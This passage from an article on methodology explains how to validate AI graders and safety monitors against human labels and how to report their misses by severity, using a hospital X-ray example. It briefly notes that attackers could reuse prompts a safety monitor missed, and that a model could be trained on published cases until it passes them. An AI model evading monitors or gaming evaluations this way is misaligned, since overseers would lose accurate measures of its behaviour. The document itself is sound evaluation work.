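In the X-ray example, the AI flags 1.39% of the 10,000 images. Suppose radiologists label 1,000 random images and find ten dangerous ones, while the AI flags 14 of the same 1,000. The AI's rate in the subset is 0.4 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 1.39% gives an estimate of 0.99%, close to the true rate of 1%.

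The radiologists' labels alone would have given an estimate of 1%, so the AI only narrows the confidence interval. How much it does so depends on the correlation ρ between the AI's verdicts and the human ones. At best, each human label gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the AI. The X-ray AI agrees with the radiologist on 98.4% of images, but ρ² is only 0.11, so 500 human labels combined with the AI's verdicts are at best as precise as about 560 human labels alone.

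Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can do better with randomly chosen yes-or-no labels. They also prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the grader's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it grades. An AI grader can then save at most half of the human labels.

The limit is especially strict when violations are rare. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of cases, a grader would have to agree with people on more than 99.9% of cases to save more than half of the human labels. A grader that is wrong in 0.1% of cases makes as many mistakes as the model commits violations. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues show that at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, the AI's verdicts can be of no help.

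Their experiments used older models such as GPT-4, but the proof applies to any grader. A grader can exceed the limit if it makes far fewer mistakes than the model it grades. With a tenth as many mistakes, it could in principle make each human label worth up to 20. That is plausible for tasks where models often fail and answers are easy to check, but much harder when a model misbehaves once in a thousand cases. The proof also assumes random sampling. Stratified sampling might save more human labels, although Dorner and colleagues found that adding AI verdicts to it rarely made those labels worth more than twice as much.

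### Valid intervals for AI-graded results

Researchers often check a grader on a small sample, report high agreement, and then run statistical tests on its uncorrected scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with graders that had various biases. For ratings on a scale, the tests found false differences most often when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This may be because even a small, consistent bias looks statistically significant when a grader has little random error.

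For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk of finding a difference where there was none. But in one scenario with a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests still made this error, instead of the intended 5%. Tests corrected with prediction-powered inference stayed close to 5%, provided the human-labelled cases were a random sample. Labels collected only from flagged cases would not meet this condition.

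Arawjo recommends graders with a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers those below 0.2 not worth using. The X-ray AI would fail this test despite its 98.4% agreement. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human labels for each system being compared, which is far too few when one case in 100 is serious.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents the software library GLIDE, compares several ways of using 100 human labels on the safety benchmark R-Judge. Over 1,000 simulated repetitions, intervals that used the human labels contained the true rate about as often as they should, whether the labels came from random, stratified or active sampling (which favours cases where a label is likely to be most informative). Intervals based only on the AI's verdicts were narrower but centred on the wrong rate, so they contained the true rate much less often than they should.

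### The alternative annotator test

Many evaluators ask the simpler question of whether an AI can replace a human labeller. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases.

The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, case by case, whether the AI or that person agrees better with the remaining people. Ties count in favour of both. Because AI labels are cheaper, the AI can do up to 10 percentage points worse than a crowd worker, or 20 points worse than an expert, and still win. A statistical test decides whether the AI's result is reliably within that margin. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

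Comparing the AI with each human reviewer is more informative than reporting an agreement rate because it accounts for how much people disagree with one another. But it doesn't test whether the AI catches rare, serious cases. Suppose three radiologists agree that exactly one of 100 X-rays is dangerous, and an AI never flags anything. The AI ties with every radiologist on 99 images and loses on the dangerous one. The test allows it to trail by up to 20 percentage points, and it trails by only one, so it easily passes.

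Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In one of their datasets, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. They suggest giving more weight to cases with rarer labels. In the X-ray example, the single dangerous image would then count as much as the 99 harmless ones together, and the AI would fail. However, the result would depend almost entirely on that one image, and the effective sample size would drop from 100 to about four.

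In November 2026, a group that includes all three of the test's inventors published a successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). It repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. The AI passes if disagreement rises by reliably less than 10%. Unlike the original, this test doesn't require the same people to label every case. In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, AI labellers passed in 35% of pairings with a standard prompt and in 47% with each model's best prompt.

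The newer test is harder for an AI to pass by never flagging anything. In the X-ray example, replacing one of the three radiologists with such an AI would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 cases are often enough, but more than a third of random samples of 100 X-rays would contain no dangerous image. Both tests also treat the human labels as the standard, so an AI that misses the same emergencies as the radiologists can pass.

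## What an evaluation report should show about disagreement

Outsiders learn little from a careful sample of serious cases if the evaluators publish only an agreement rate. Medical regulators and researchers have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s, and their rules already cover most of what an AI safety evaluation should report.

### The FDA's rules for diagnostic tests

In 1998, the FDA consulted four advisory panels on several topics, including how manufacturers should handle results that disagree. The nonbinding guidance that followed in 2007 covers tests with a yes-or-no result. Its first recommendation is to report the full table of results. The table for the example with 220 people looks like this.

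| | Older test: positive | Older test: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test: positive | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| New test: negative | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 44 | 176 | 220 |

Positive agreement is 40 of 44, or 90.9%, and negative agreement is 171 of 176, or 97.2% (95% confidence interval 93.5% to 98.8%). The FDA wants reports to give the fractions as well as the percentages, so readers can see that the 90.9% comes from only 44 people.

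The FDA also wants manufacturers to state which total they divided by. In its other example, Test A detects 40 of the 59 people who test positive on the established test, so its positive agreement is 67.8%. The established test confirms 40 of Test A's 41 positives, so a manufacturer who divided by 41 instead of 59 could advertise 97.6% agreement for a test that misses 19 people.

Manufacturers may send the nine disagreements in the table to a further test, but the FDA wants those results in a separate table. The original agreement stays at 95.9% rather than rising to 99.5%. Repeating either of the two original tests gives no useful evidence of which was right, and asking an AI grader to reconsider its own verdict has the same weakness. The FDA also rejects any comparison in which the new test's result helped to determine the "correct" answer. Human labels don't meet this standard if the annotators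 could see the AI's suggestion.

Evaluations need a rule for unclear results, because discarding them can bias the estimates. As one option, the FDA suggests calculating the estimates twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Manufacturers should disclose how many people they planned to test, how many they tested and how many they left out. They should also break down the results by site and by relevant clinical and demographic group. The guidance does not specifically recommend a breakdown by severity, though a manufacturer could define clinical groups that way.

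### Guidelines for agreement studies and medical AI

The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) date from 2011 and cover both human raters and instruments. The 15 items in the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) include the sampling method, the reason for the sample size, the raters' training, and whether they worked independently. Researchers also have to specify which raters the result is meant to represent. An AI grader that agrees with the two people who designed a benchmark may still disagree with nurses or content moderators.

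These questions are hard to settle after a study has been run. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018) describes a student in Denmark who compared two ways of examining arteries at 2,625 points. All the points came from five blood vessels in three patients, and the standard analysis didn't suit such closely related measurements. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, nobody reported the agreement results. An AI evaluation with 2,000 transcripts from ten scenarios could have the same problem.

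*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older medical standard to AI. Researchers who follow it report the AI's results against the reference standard, give confidence intervals, and explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results. They also disclose whether the people who set the reference standard could see the AI's output. That access was the main weakness behind Doctronic's 99.2% figure.

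STARD-AI requires researchers to report how severe the disease was among the patients who had it, but not how accurate the AI was at each level of severity. A study could therefore report that 20 of its 100 patients were critically ill without reporting how many of those 20 the AI missed. Another item covers error analysis, but only if the researchers did one. One team that filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a study of acoustic data left the spaces for error analysis and intended sample size blank.

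For AI graders, the nearest equivalent is the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol in *Reliability without Validity*. It has five steps for anyone about to deploy a grader:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to the agreement rate, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure how often the grader favours one position.
3. Repeat the test at least three times.
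4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with labels for preference and one with labels for correctness.
5. If the grader's reliability across repeated runs exceeds 0.95, check that it doesn't choose one position 60% of the time or more.

These steps would expose a consistent but biased grader such as Qwen 3 8B. They would not expose one that misses the worst violations, because none of them concerns severity or the direction of errors. The first step also conflicts with the advice of Biswas, who considers kappa unsuitable as a primary measure. In one of Biswas's examples, a test with 70% sensitivity and a test with 99% sensitivity both have a kappa of 0.45. (The first has the higher specificity, 82% against 68%, and the two kappas coincide when about 20% of people have the condition.)

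### What a safety evaluation should print

The full table of verdicts can make a grader look better or worse than its agreement rate does. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares AI systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, some of which an attacker has falsified. An AI grader sorted 384 answers into seven categories and matched the human label on 86.5% of them. It recognised only two of the 13 correct but uncertain answers, though missing these probably does little harm. It caught 55 of the 57 confidently wrong answers, which are more dangerous.

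But the grader also credited 33 answers with detecting the attack, while people credited only 16. Someone who relied on the grader would think the systems notice attacks about twice as often as they do. When the researchers merged the seven categories into five, agreement rose to 88.0%, and the 13 uncertain answers were no longer counted separately.

An evaluation report should include both the agreement rate and the score a reviewer would get by always choosing the most common label. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes this baseline for 54 graded responses. Its AI grader scored at or near the baseline on most kinds of label, so the paper presents the test as a negative result.

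The evaluation report should next give results by severity, with counts, confidence intervals, and separate figures for misses and false alarms. It can also help to divide results in other ways, such as by who wrote the material being graded. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, the grader GPT-5.6 Luna had a kappa of 0.76 on situation reports written by professionals but only 0.47 on those written by machines, the ones the researchers most needed it to judge.

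Agreement between people is a fair standard for an AI grader's agreement with people only if both are measured on the same cases. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect the rules of research integrity. Three people each labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request, and each pair of people agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of them. Agreement was lowest on covert requests, both among the people and between people and AI graders, so those cases seem to be hard for both. In *MUSE* (2026), a safety-testing platform, kappa was 0.61 between the AI grader and people on 140 responses, and 0.56 between two people on 50 responses. Because the samples differ, *MUSE* draws no conclusion about which agreement is higher.

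A report should also state what each reviewer, human or AI, saw and when. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, the grader's instructions included the expected behaviour for each item, so the paper describes its agreement figures as an upper bound.

Evaluators should set the rules for ties and exclusions before they see any results. MUSE sampled 170 responses, but 30 have no valid AI verdict because a content filter blocked them. Leaving out such cases may make a grader look better than it is, since a filter is more likely to block the most harmful material. If the report gives the number of excluded cases, readers can at least work out the worst case.

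If another reviewer settles disagreements, the report should include the tables from before and after that review, and the number of agreed cases the reviewer also checked. Somebody should also read every disagreement at the highest severity level and publish a short account of whether the AI or the human reviewer was right, and what would have happened if the AI's verdict had stood. This usually doesn't take long, because serious cases are rare.

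### A model report

To see how a hospital could report the X-ray example, suppose that 20 of the 100 dangerous images show conditions that need treatment within the hour, and that a second radiologist has also read all 10,000 images.

| Severity, defined before the test | Images | AI correct | 95% interval for the AI | Second radiologist correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment within the hour | 20 | 5 (25%) | 11% to 47% | 19 (95%) |
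| Treatment today | 80 | 35 (44%) | 33% to 55% | 72 (90%) |
| Can wait | 9,900 | 9,801 (99.0%) | 98.8% to 99.2% | 9,850 (99.5%) |
| All images | 10,000 | 9,841 (98.4%) | 98.1% to 98.6% | 9,941 (99.4%) |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direction of errors | The AI missed 60 dangerous images and flagged 99 harmless ones. |
| Reference standard | The first radiologist's verdict. |
| Who saw what | Neither radiologist saw the AI's verdict or the other's. |
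| Exclusions | The AI gave no verdict on 50 further images, five of them dangerous. Sensitivity is 43% (45 of 105) if these count as flags and 38% (40 of 105) if they count as passes. |
| Settling disagreements | Three other radiologists, who saw no earlier verdicts, read all 159 disagreements between the AI and the first radiologist, plus 300 random images on which the two agreed. They upheld the first radiologist every time. |
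| Serious disagreements | The AI missed 15 images that needed treatment within the hour. It missed 11 of 12 from portable machines and 4 of 8 from fixed ones. |

The AI's overall score is only one percentage point below the second radiologist's, but the gap is 70 points among the most urgent images. With so few images, the difference between portable and fixed machines could be due to chance, but it is an obvious thing for the hospital to investigate. The reference standard also has a limit. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 300 agreed images is compatible with an error rate as high as 1%, or about 98 of the 9,841 agreed images. The hospital would have to check many more agreed images to rule out a substantial number of emergencies that both the AI and the first radiologist missed.

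### Which figure to put first

Most readers will remember only one number from a report, so evaluators need to choose it carefully. The table lists four options, calculated from the model report.

| Headline figure | AI | Second radiologist | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.75 | Checking whether people apply the same rules consistently |
| Balanced accuracy | 69.5% | 95.2% | Choosing a grader to compare how often models misbehave |
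| Sensitivity at the highest severity | 25% | 95% | Deciding whether an AI may pass cases that no person reads |
| Expected harm, in false alarms | 9,849 | 950 | Choosing between systems when the costs of errors are known |

*Expected harm counts a miss as 500 false alarms if the patient needs treatment within the hour, and as 50 if the patient needs it today.*

All four figures are better for the second radiologist, but they can conflict when two systems have different strengths. Biswas compares a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity with one that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If 10% of people have the condition, kappa is 0.53 for the first test and 0.40 for the second, although the first misses twice as many patients. Balanced accuracy is 85% for both, and sensitivity is higher for the second. Among 1,000 people, the second test misses 10 fewer patients but raises 90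 more false alarms, so it causes less expected harm if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

Kappa makes most sense when neither rater is the standard, for example when evaluators want to know whether two annotators understand the instructions the same way. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the right answers are known. They prefer balanced accuracy, which suits comparisons between models. With more than two categories, however, it gives each category equal weight, even if mistakes in some of them do little harm. Balanced accuracy in *Architecture Matters* would be about 75%, well below the agreement rate of 86.5%, largely because of the 13 uncertain answers.

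Expected harm, the cost-weighted error described earlier, is the most complete of the four because it covers both kinds of error at every level. But calculating it requires a figure for the harm each error causes. A hospital may be able to estimate what an unnecessary scan costs, but there is no agreed figure for the harm caused when a model helps someone build a weapon.

A report meant to inform a decision about removing human review should begin with the AI's sensitivity at the highest severity, because missing those cases is the failure that human review was there to prevent. It should give the false-alarm rate alongside, since an AI that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. The hospital's report could begin, "The AI flagged 5 of the 20 most urgent images and 1% of the harmless ones."

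### Consistency as well as averages

Any of these figures can hide how much an AI's verdict on the same case varies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this variation with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 86%.

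Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also wrote the original questions so that at least one of five models would sometimes fail, and the 86% is therefore not an estimate for easy questions in general. But a user who needs the right answer every time will care about the lower figure, which the single-try average does not show.

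The same distinction matters for AI graders. Suppose two graders each catch 90 of 100 serious cases in an average run. The first always catches the same 90, while the second has a 90% chance of catching each case on each run. If evaluators run each grader three times and act on any flag, the first misses 10% of the cases and the second about 0.1%. If they count only cases caught in all three runs, the first scores 90% and the second about 73%.

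A report should state how many serious cases the grader caught in every run, in only some runs, and in no runs. Running the grader repeatedly can recover the cases it sometimes catches, but also produces more false alarms. Catching the cases it always misses requires a different grader or a person. Evaluators can make the same count across reworded versions of each case.

### Objections to reporting by severity

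Deciding that one mistake is worse than another is a value judgement, and developers may define the severity levels to suit themselves. If the hospital had reserved its highest level for two images that the AI happened to catch, sensitivity at that level would be 100%. But the agreement rate also contains a value judgement, because it weights every error equally. Evaluators can limit manipulation by defining the levels in advance, publishing examples of each, and reporting how often two people agree when they assign the levels independently. If the report gives the counts for each level, readers who disagree with the definitions can merge levels or apply their own weights.

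Small groups also give noisy figures. The interval for the 20 most urgent X-rays is wide, from 11% to 47%, but it is enough to show that the AI can't replace a radiologist. When a group has only three cases, evaluators can report "missed two of three" and leave out the percentage.

The more groups evaluators test for differences in an AI's performance, the more likely they are to find one that isn't there. If the AI performs equally well in 20 groups and each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Evaluators should therefore name the few groups that matter most before testing and label any other pattern as exploratory.

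Evaluators can also construct serious cases to add to the real ones. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing graders on known errors of varying severity, to see whether they can tell minor errors from life-threatening ones. Evaluators should report the constructed cases separately, because they may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

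The human labels may themselves be wrong. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which proposes exams run by AI, collects evidence that people are unreliable graders. In 1912 and 1913, teachers who graded identical exams gave marks dozens of points apart. In a more recent study, 28 graders of computing work used the same marking scheme but showed almost no consistency with one another, or with themselves when they regraded the same work. In a British clinical examination for doctors, the examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

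This evidence is a good reason to distrust any figure that treats one person's label as the truth, including the ordinary agreement rate. A detailed report makes the problem easier to see by including how often people agree with each other on the same cases and what independent reviewers found when they checked both agreements and disagreements. A disagreement about a possible emergency is also worth investigating whether the AI or the human was right, because the hospital may learn that its own staff missed an emergency.

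If a report publishes the failures it found, an attacker could reuse a prompt that a safety monitor missed, and a developer could train a model on the published cases until it passes them without improving on similar ones. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their questions, chosen to represent the different categories, and kept the rest private. Safety evaluators could similarly publish the counts for every level and a description of each kind of failure, but show the dangerous transcripts only to outside auditors. If a later model does much better on the public cases than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. Most readers will have to trust the auditors about the private cases, so the report should name the auditors and give the number of cases they read.

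Managers and regulators can make a yes-or-no decision using a rule with several conditions instead of a single number. For example, a hospital might let the AI work alone only if the evidence shows, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 2% of the most urgent cases and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of harmless ones. Even if the AI missed no urgent cases, the hospital would need to test it on about 150 of them to meet the first condition, so a test with 20 would be too small.
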